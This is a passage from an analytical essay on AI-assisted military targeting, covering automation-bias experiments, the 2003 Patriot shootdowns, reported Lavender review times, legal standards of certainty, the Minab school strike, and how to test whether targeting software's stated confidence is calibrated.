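| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Neither group showed a significant difference in how it responded to AI and human advice. The cadets cared more about testing, changing 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6% when it was not.

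The paper's main figures for automation bias, 3.9% and 9.0%, appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the AI was right. The 8.3% and 18.2% in the last row are better estimates of how often people gave in to wrong AI advice.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, but its counts do not support this. The AI advice was right in about 260 of the roughly 520 easier rounds that cadets completed with it, and the paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice. Cadets who did well in practice are unlikely to have rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions, so the figure probably includes cases where they kept an answer that already agreed with the advice.

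Some of the public's errors may reflect a lack of skill. Their practice scores were barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, so something else about the cadets seems to matter. It could be military training, selection or motivation.

The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, had nothing at stake, and had less experience than the officers who approve targets. The experiment could not measure errors of omission. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, so reviewers who see the software's label first may defer to it more often. The advice was wrong about half the time, but a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently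 accurate. Better software could therefore make reviewers worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

The public sample came from an earlier study of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It estimated that people with the least AI background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The study counted changes whether the advice was right or wrong, so it shows who defers to AI but not who makes more mistakes.

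### How a machine's confidence affects the reviewer's

A reviewer may copy the software's confidence as well as its answer. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They trained with the correct answers, practised with predictions from a model that was right about 94% of the time, and then took a test without the model. During practice, one group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, another saw probabilities recalibrated to match its accuracy, and a third saw only its yes-or-no predictions.

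Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20. All three groups became slightly more accurate, with no clear difference between them. The novices started out overconfident, and they seem to have learned from the cautious model to give fewer extreme answers.

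The paper also cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence shifted towards the AI's, which made the overconfident majority even worse calibrated. If a reviewer sees an AI confidence score of 98% and then reports being 95% sure, the reviewer's confidence may largely reflect that score.

This is a poor argument for showing falsely low probabilities in real target files. The benefit appeared in a later test without the model, in which half the images showed cancerous cells. A false probability would also distort any calculation that used it. Cautious displays might be useful in training exercises.

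### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can fire automatically. In 2003, its crews had to decide whether to trust its classifications, although it did not rely on open-source evidence or modern AI.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The Tornado appeared on the crew's display as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide. The Patriot system sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power.

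Patriot used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying the object as a missile, so anyone who took the silence as separate confirmation of the symbol on the screen would have been counting the same evidence twice.

The crew lacked independent checks on Patriot's classification of the aircraft. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. The inquiry thought this view would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing.

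Commanders then added a human check, which failed too. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that they kept launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. The batteries stayed in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but with the batteries in automatic mode, the order in effect approved the shot. The first available launcher fired automatically, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

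True targets were also very rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft, only about one for every 20,000 flights, but these made up 18% of its 11 engagements.

Official accounts of the Tornado's loss differed in emphasis. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), CENTCOM said the aircraft's failed transponder had led to the misidentification. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. The RAF inquiry criticised Patriot's classification criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. Its reviewing commander recommended checking every aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and ensuring that any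 failure triggered a cockpit warning.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the board's advice to train crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". It also quotes an Army inquiry that called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of" crews with such limited training.

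Hawley includes automation bias among the causes but traces it to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but operator training never included the warnings. Patriot's organisational culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". A crew that has learned to trust the system is following policy, so correcting individual bias would not be enough. The Army later taught trainees to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

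### Reported review times for Lavender

The most quoted review time in AI-assisted targeting is 20 seconds, which comes from an unnamed Israeli officer who used Lavender. Longreads (2024), excerpting the +972 Magazine investigation, reports that the officer spent this time checking that the marked person was male, and that the army did not require staff to examine the raw intelligence. The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* quotes a Lavender user who claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human" apart from giving approval. Both outlets relied on the same six officers, and the 20-second figure appears to be one officer's description of their own work.

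Checking a person's sex can catch only some mistakes. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and all the real militants are men. If half of the 100 are women, the check reduces the error rate from 10% to about 5%. If 90 of the 100 are men, such as police officers or male relatives using a militant's old phone, the error rate falls only to about 9%.

The IDF says its directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that they meet legal definitions. Opinio Juris considers this partly compatible with the reports of 20-second reviews, and asks whether anyone vetted the targets after the machine's initial assessment. An officer under pressure may spend only 20 seconds on a target even if a directive requires a proper examination. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were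 probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the military used AI more for speed than accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems.

If the officer's account is right, the lack of time was partly a choice. Reviewing each of the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked for ten minutes would take about 6,200 hours, or 39 days for 20 analysts working eight hours a day. At 20 seconds each, the reviews would take about 206 hours.

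### Designs for independent review

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the software's conclusion. Suppose the software produces 1,000 files, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer working this way agrees with 90% of the right files and 20% of the wrong ones. The military would approve 830 files, 20 of them (2.4%) wrong, and hold back 90 real targets. If seeing the software's conclusion first led the reviewer to accept 60% of the wrong files, the military would approve 60 wrong files instead of 20.

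The West Point experiment supports this design only indirectly. Participants who answered before seeing the advice usually resisted it when it was wrong, but no group saw the advice first, so the experiment cannot show how much the order helped.

Another option is to assign someone to argue against the target. After the Kabul strike, the Air Force inspector general recommended a "red team" to challenge a strike team's conclusions. This addresses confirmation bias directly, but the recommendation doesn't show that it works. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that real disagreement improved a group's thinking more than an assigned devil's advocate did. Objecting to every file is no more informative than approving every file, so an opponent is useful when they find facts that others can check, such as a school's entry in a business directory.

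Reviewers can also examine the raw evidence instead of a summary. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best defences against automation bias encourage people to question and independently verify the machine's output. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. Those rounds hid more of the aircraft and could also allow less time, so the difference could be due to poorer evidence, time pressure or both.

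Seeing the raw evidence is not enough for reviewers to catch a wrong match. They would be more likely to catch one if they saw a video without the software's label or location and had to say what it shows and where it was filmed, rather than whether it confirms a weapons store.

### When review takes too long

Delay can also kill people. Hawley supports a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm crews trying to review each shot. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission. Hawley says this effectively put them out of action, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done.

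People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

These objections are much weaker for a building that has been on a target list for years. No launch was imminent from the school in Minab, and reviewers could have checked it long before the war, although the Pentagon had cut most of the staff who specialised in finding civilians. Reviewers can check fixed sites in advance, even though a commander may want to strike many of them at once for surprise.

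## How certain an attacker must be

Some doubt usually remains after review, and a commander has to decide whether it is small enough for the attack to go ahead. The main legal rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. Under Article 52, if there is doubt whether a normally civilian building, such as a house or school, is being used for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

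None of the three articles mentions a probability. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so an attacker with more time has to do more. Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* applies this to the 2015 strike on two homes in Mosul. The US-led coalition had filmed the homes for 95 minutes over three days, and the disclosed parts of its report give no reason why it could not have filmed for longer. The footage showed men opening a gate for vehicles, which happens at both family homes and headquarters, so this evidence had a likelihood ratio of about 1. *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* argues that verification means looking for evidence inconsistent with civilian use.

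The Protocol has 174 parties, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not among them. Boothby, a former legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, argues in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) that these rules still bind all three as customary law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also regards the duty to verify as customary. Kumar reports in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026) that the United States accepts a general duty of precaution but for years rejected the presumption of civilian status.

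### The 2023 revision of the US manual

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to state that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. It warned that such a presumption might demand more certainty than is possible in war and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Speculation is not enough, so commanders cannot target a man based on his age and sex alone.

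In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Michael Meier, a senior civilian adviser to the US Army's top lawyer, welcomed the change, writing that it corrected a misstatement of the law and described what US forces already did. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, Voss (2023) notes that the revision also covers feasible precautions to verify a target, but says the changes create confusion about how to apply them.

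Much of the confusion concerns the word "indicates". A social media post with a likelihood ratio of 4 does indicate that the walled compound is a weapons store, but the probability that it is one is still only 17%. A practitioner's reply to the revision, also titled *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, objects that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that military lawyers cannot tell a commander how much certainty overcomes the presumption. The complaint is fair, but the old manual didn't specify how much certainty was enough either, and required only a decision in good faith.

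### "Reasonable certainty" and "near certainty"

US policy has used two phrases that sound more exact, "near certainty" and "reasonable certainty". For strikes outside areas of active hostilities, President Obama in 2013 required near certainty that a terrorist target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. President Trump's 2017 rules lowered the first requirement to reasonable certainty, and President Biden restored near certainty in 2022. According to press reports in early 2025, the second Trump administration had relaxed the limits on such strikes again.

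In war zones, US forces have usually needed "positive identification" of a target, which military guidance defines as reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate. The 2026 war with Iran was open fighting between states, so reasonable certainty is the more likely standard for the strike on the school in Minab. This is an inference, because rules of engagement are usually secret.

Neither "reasonable certainty" nor "near certainty" has an official percentage. If one commander takes reasonable certainty to mean 80% and another takes near certainty to mean 95%, then of 1,000 targets that only just qualify, about 200 would be false identifications at 80% and about 50 at 95%. Two commanders could also differ this much over what one of the phrases means.

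### A threshold based on costs

Decision theory offers a way to choose the percentage. Let *p* be the probability that the compound is a weapons store, C1 the cost of a wrongful strike and C2 the cost of missing a real target. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Attacking is the better choice only if

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

| How much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed target | Probability needed to attack |
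|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 4 times worse | 80% |
| 19 times worse | 95% |
| 99 times worse | 99% |

At the software's estimate of a 98% chance that the compound is a weapons store, attacking it would be justified unless destroying a harmless compound was more than about 50 times worse than missing a weapons store. At the corrected estimate of 10%, an attack would be justified only if missing a weapons store was more than nine times worse than destroying a harmless compound. The errors in the file would therefore change the decision under almost any plausible view of how bad each mistake would be.

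A commander can often wait and check, but the formula covers only attacking and holding back. Suppose a wrongful strike is 19 times worse than a missed target, and the probability that the site is a real target really is 98%. The expected harm from attacking now is 0.02 × 19, or 0.38 missed targets. A further check that catches 90% of harmless sites, and never mistakes a real target for a harmless site, would cut that to 0.038. Even though the 98% probability passes the threshold, the check is worth making unless the delay gives a real target more than about a 35% chance of escaping.

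Any commander who attacks without complete certainty has accepted some ratio between the harm of a wrongful strike and the harm of a missed target. One who attacks when 80% certain is treating a wrongful strike as at most four times as bad as a missed target. Many people object that lives cannot be weighed this way, but leaving the ratio unstated makes it harder for others to challenge.

The objection is stronger in extreme cases. If a commander believes a missed target is 99 times worse than a wrongful strike, the threshold falls to 1%, and the formula allows destroying 99 harmless buildings to hit one store. The law forbids attacks on civilians however large the expected gain, so the formula needs a minimum threshold that applies no matter how much worse the commander considers a missed target.

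The harm a wrong decision would do also varies from case to case. The formula can allow for this, but the commander who wants to attack may also be the person estimating the target's value. C1 is also easy to get wrong, because it has to be the harm expected if the identification is false. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that an officer who believed the Minab school was an unoccupied military building might have expected very little harm to civilians. That estimate assumes the identification is correct, so it doesn't measure the harm a mistake would do.

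Finally, a number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Changing one assumption at a time produced estimates for the compound from 0.2% to 56%. All are far below 95%, so the imprecision doesn't affect the decision here. If the estimates had ranged from 90% to 99%, the formula could not have determined the decision without more evidence. The formula also can't show whether a stated 95% is believable.

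### Disagreement over how much doubt prevents an attack

States and lawyers interpret the rule of doubt differently. Except for the current US position, the table follows Just Security's article on ambiguity, which predates the manual's revision:

| Who | What prevents an attack |
|---|---|
| The Netherlands, Spain, the Special Court for Sierra Leone | Any doubt |
| France, the United Kingdom | Substantial doubt, unless holding back would endanger troops or their military position |
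| The ICRC | An amount of doubt that depends on the target's military value and the possible harm to civilians |
| Many military lawyers | Doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back |
| The article's own proposal | Lack of a clear preponderance of reliable evidence, or a higher standard if the stakes require it |
| The United States since 2023 | Available information, assessed in good faith, that doesn't indicate a military objective |

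None of these positions sets a percentage. The Dutch and Spanish standard comes closest, but taken literally it requires 100% certainty, which would rule out almost every attack. Meier writes that no serious commentator thinks customary law requires a presumption whenever there is any doubt. A lower fixed number, such as 95%, would be workable and hard to bend under pressure, but it would set the same threshold for a crowded apartment block as for an isolated rocket launcher about to fire.

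The ICRC's sliding standard resembles the cost formula because the certainty it requires rises with the possible harm to civilians and falls with the target's value. According to Just Security's article, the reasonable-attacker test should give similar results, since a reasonable attacker would weigh the same things. That may be optimistic, because people's idea of a reasonable attacker depends partly on what attackers usually do. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) warn that if fast, AI-assisted campaigns become normal, courts and commanders may come to accept less checking as reasonable.

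A sliding standard with a minimum seems the most defensible of these. The minimum prevents a commander from justifying an attack on weak evidence by exaggerating the target's value, and the sliding scale requires more certainty when a building might be full of people.

### One strike or a whole campaign

A military could apply a standard of certainty to each strike or to the average across a campaign, but an average can hide very weak cases. If 900 targets each have a 99% probability of being military and another 100 each have 59%, the average is 95%. A commander who looked only at the average would approve all 1,000, including the 100 that were not much more likely to be military than civilian.

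The law requires attackers to verify the target of each strike. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* explains that no general set of measures satisfies article 57, because each attack needs its own. The accuracy of other strikes does not protect a family in one of the 100 doubtful buildings.

Some precautions only work across a campaign, though. An officer reviewing one file cannot repair a database, hire analysts or slow the pace of attacks. For this reason, commentators cited by Kumar argue that the duty to gather information in advance can extend to the highest levels of command. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets struck in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran. A commander who sets such a pace limits how much checking is feasible for each target, and so should have to justify the pace as well as the individual strikes.

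### The legal assessment of Minab

Most published analyses agree that US forces probably broke the duty to verify if they hit the school because of an outdated record, as the evidence suggests. Just Security's analysis of the strike stresses that the site was fixed and that unclassified satellite images showed its conversion to a school. It adds that striking a civilian object on its face breaches the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets, although the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith mistake as a defence. In April, more than 100 US-based international law experts said that the strike probably violated the law and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

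Boothby agrees that the attack appears to have breached the rules protecting civilians. He cautions that investigators must judge the planners by the information they had at the time, but also says that attackers must collect as much relevant information as they can. The long military build-up before the war gave the planners plenty of opportunity to do so. He thinks Iran clearly breached its own duty to protect civilians by locating a school beside a base. Under the Protocol, a breach by one side doesn't release the other from its duties.

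The threshold formula alone would not settle whether to strike. Suppose planners had good reason to be 99% sure the building was military, and suppose only lives count. The mistaken strike killed 157 people, by the best-documented count. If destroying a real barracks would have saved ten lives, the threshold is 157/167, or 94%, and the strike would be justified. If it would have saved one, the threshold is 99.4%, and the strike would not be justified. In both cases, checking first was the better choice, because looking at recent images would have taken minutes and the building could not move.

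Whether anyone committed a war crime depends on their state of mind. Marta Bo, a researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime but can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She considers the failure at Minab so obvious that it would be hard to argue the planners had not at least consciously accepted the risk. Just Security's analysis argues instead that a mistake caused by stale data falls well short of the intent required by the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined. The analysis presents dereliction of duty under US military law as a more realistic charge, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

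Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, argues that recklessness is enough for a war crime, citing a 2003 judgment of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. She accepts that scholars disagree and that the US military generally takes "willfully" to mean "deliberately". After a 2015 US strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, the military acknowledged that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but said the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

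Recklessness is harder to judge when people know that a long target list almost certainly contains errors but not where they are. According to Just Security's analysis, commanders are unlikely to be criminally liable unless someone specifically warned them about the building. Woodcock and Dorsey give more weight to general warnings. They cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that staff had routinely told superiors that records went unreviewed for years, despite a requirement to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. If that is true, leaders knew of the general danger, but it does not show that whoever approved this strike knew about the school.

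The UN fact-finding mission took the stricter view in September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission attributed the attack to a reckless failure to verify the target, but could have made a more convincing case. The word "indiscriminate" is also open to dispute, because the missiles seem to have hit the building US forces aimed at.

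The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information. In June, President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made", according to Lotz. Other officials have said that the United States would not deliberately target a school. These statements deny intent but do not address whether US forces did enough to verify the target.

Under the Pentagon's manual, whether planners could claim good faith depends largely on what counts as "available" information. If it means only what was in the target file, they could make that claim, because the old database label indicated a military objective. If it includes whatever a feasible check would have found, such as the playground in satellite images or the school's business listings, their claim is much weaker. The second reading fits better with a duty to verify, because otherwise an attacker could avoid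 doubt by not looking.

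## Testing whether stated confidence can be trusted

A rule that allows attacks at 95% certainty works as intended only if about 95% of the targets given that figure really are military. One strike can't show whether they are, because a harmless compound rated 98% might be the one in 50 expected to be wrong at that rating. Testers have to collect many judgements, find out the truth about each one, and compare the stated confidence with how often the judgements were right.

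### Three measures of calibration

Suppose a program rates 1,000 compounds, and inspectors later visit all of them:

| Stated probability of a weapons store | Compounds | Actual stores | Share that are stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| 30% | 200 | 64 | 32% |
| 70% | 150 | 108 | 72% |
| 98% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability along the bottom and the actual share up the side. Perfectly calibrated groups lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones lie below it. Here three points are close to the diagonal, but the point for 98% is 18 percentage points below it.

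Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between the stated and actual figures, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 18 = 2.2 percentage points

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, doesn't need groups. It is the average squared difference between each compound's stated probability and its true value, which is 1 for a store and 0 for anything else, so lower scores are better. A store rated 98% adds 0.0004 to the total before averaging, while a harmless compound rated 98% adds 0.96. This program scores 0.107. A program that gave every compound the overall share of stores, 23.6%, would have a calibration error of zero but a Brier score of 0.180, because it wouldn't distinguish stores from other compounds.

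The first program is overconfident in the cases where a commander would attack, even though both of its averages look good. With a threshold of 95%, all 50 compounds in the top group qualify. The commander would expect one of them to be harmless, but ten would be. This barely affects the averages because the top group is only 5% of the cases. Correctly rating those compounds at 80% would have improved the program's Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.105.

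Grouping cases too broadly can hide the failure further. If a tester put every case above 50% into one group, the average stated probability would be 77% and the actual share 74%, so the 18-point gap would shrink to three points. Testers therefore need to report results separately for cases above the attack threshold. Overconfidence is also likely to be worst there, since the highest scores tend to include the compounds that the program has overestimated most.

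### How many cases a test needs

Few cases reach the top group, so a clean record there may mean little. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate, which is roughly 3/*n*:

| Independent cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
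| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error among the 300 test cases would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

Cases from the same city count for fewer, because they share image quality, building styles and local informants. Suppose the 300 cases come from ten cities, 30 from each, and errors in the same city have a correlation of 0.2. The formula for the effective number of reports makes each city worth 4.4 independent cases. The total is then 44, and the bound rises from 1% to about 6.6%. (The formula is only a rough guide when errors are rare.)

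Some failures, such as an outdated database, affect a whole campaign, so each campaign counts as roughly one case when testing for them. After five campaigns without such a failure, the upper bound on the chance of one in the next would still be 45%.

### Why the truth is so often missing

The invented table depended on inspectors who visited every compound. A military at war has nobody to do this, and the cases it does learn about are unrepresentative. If it attacks only the 50 compounds rated 98%, it may never find out what the other 950 were. It then can't tell how many weapons stores it missed, or whether 70% of the compounds rated 70% were weapons stores.

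Mistakes among the 50 strikes can also go unrecorded. Suppose residents report five of the ten mistaken strikes, and the military accepts two of those reports. The military will then record an error rate of 4% when the real rate is 20%.

Records of civilian deaths can differ widely, as they do in Somalia. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command (AFRICOM) acknowledged two civilian deaths from more than a decade of strikes and raids. Defense One (2019) cited the think tank New America's count of two to 18 civilian casualties since 2017. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths graded as fair or confirmed, but only five that US forces have confirmed. It also lists 3,192 to 4,877 militants reportedly killed. Depending on which Airwars figures are used, civilians make up 0.1% to 5% of the dead. A tester who used these records to check calibration would face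 the same fiftyfold uncertainty, although the civilian share of deaths isn't an error rate for identification.

Official information about Somalia has since become scarcer. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. The Guardian (2026) found that a US strike on the town of Jamaame had killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. Six months later there was no sign of an investigation, and the United States had not admitted any civilian deaths there.

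The U.S. military sometimes acknowledges killing large numbers of civilians. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report to Congress about two attacks in Yemen in 2025. But Zahn writes in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026) that the military has still not accounted for dozens of victims from that year.

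A military could reduce the bias by investigating a random sample of approved and rejected files, whether or not anyone complained about them. It would still have trouble inspecting sites in enemy territory.

### The missing review of Minab

Even a strike that attracts worldwide attention may not get the usual review. The US military normally assesses a strike's results in three phases, according to three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. The first two check basics such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. After the Minab strike, the military finished the first two phases within a week. By early July nobody had ordered the third. The sources said this was unprecedented for such a prominent case.

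A US official disputed that this was a lapse, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase and that the two could not run together. One of CNN's sources said they could have. The official said the findings, which CENTCOM received in April, had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and needed further examination.

Another explanation is that senior leaders didn't want an awkward answer. In 2025 a third-phase assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. An anonymous source told CNN that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat. That is one person's account of other people's motives, but any agency that expects punishment for finding errors will find fewer of them, and the system will look better calibrated than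 it is.

O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told him that without assessing operations that involve AI, "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse".

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Testing the software requires a record of whether it was involved in a strike, as well as knowledge of what happened to the target. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who, his family said, was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence,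 according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent.

That month Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, had told Bloomberg that computer vision helped "to identify where there might be threats". Airwars and The Independent asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 Moore had described.

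Both statements could be true if nobody had looked. Airwars, which has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments, says they don't examine the technology used to choose targets. Such an assessment would contain no indication of AI whether or not analysts had used it, so the lack of any indication isn't evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1).

The question mark in the investigation's title is justified, because Moore's quoted words don't establish that AI helped select every target, and it is unclear whether anyone misidentified the car. If the car was a military target, al-Rawi's death was a failure to notice or protect a bystander, which would be a fault in a different part of the system from target identification.

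Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Project Maven, created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If target files kept that label, along with the software's version and stated confidence, investigators could still determine AI's role years later.

### The Somalia analysis

With no record of individual strikes, researchers can only compare periods. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, published by Airwars in partnership with The Intercept, looked at Somalia before and after December 2017, when the US military introduced Maven's computer vision there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, from which the deaths per strike follow:

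| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose by a factor of about 3.2 and strikes by a factor of 2.4, so most of the increase came from the number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians went from about nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153. If the true share had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten, even assuming the strikes were independent.

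In March 2017, President Trump also loosened the rules by designating parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the requirement for near certainty about the target and civilians. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, AFRICOM could then kill anyone it judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabab, whereas for most of the Obama years the person had to threaten the United States. AFRICOM also had to coordinate less with intelligence agencies before a strike. Bot Mutiny adds that officers further down the chain of command could approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

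Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes or the harm from each one. They also don't line up neatly with the two periods. The looser rules applied for the last nine months of the "before" period, and The War Horse notes that President Obama had already widened the authority for strikes in 2016. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of Maven from the effects of the policies, or the effect of one policy from that of another.

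Shabibi's subtitle, that the analysis found no evidence that AI reduced harm, is fair. Anyone who claims that Maven made strikes in Somalia much safer has to explain why the share that harmed civilians didn't fall. But the data can't show that Maven increased harm. The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. A much better test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets.

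### Where the 60% figure for Maven comes from

Many articles say that Maven is 60% accurate, a figure that comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in the tests Bloomberg described, while analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) specifies that 60% was the rate for identifying a tank in good weather.

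Sources that report a lower figure, about 30%, disagree about when it applies. The Brennan Center mentions snow, Military Times bad weather or poor visibility, and Airwars deserts such as western Iraq. DeepLearning.AI, however, says that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate fell elsewhere. These sources could be describing different test results or the same one.

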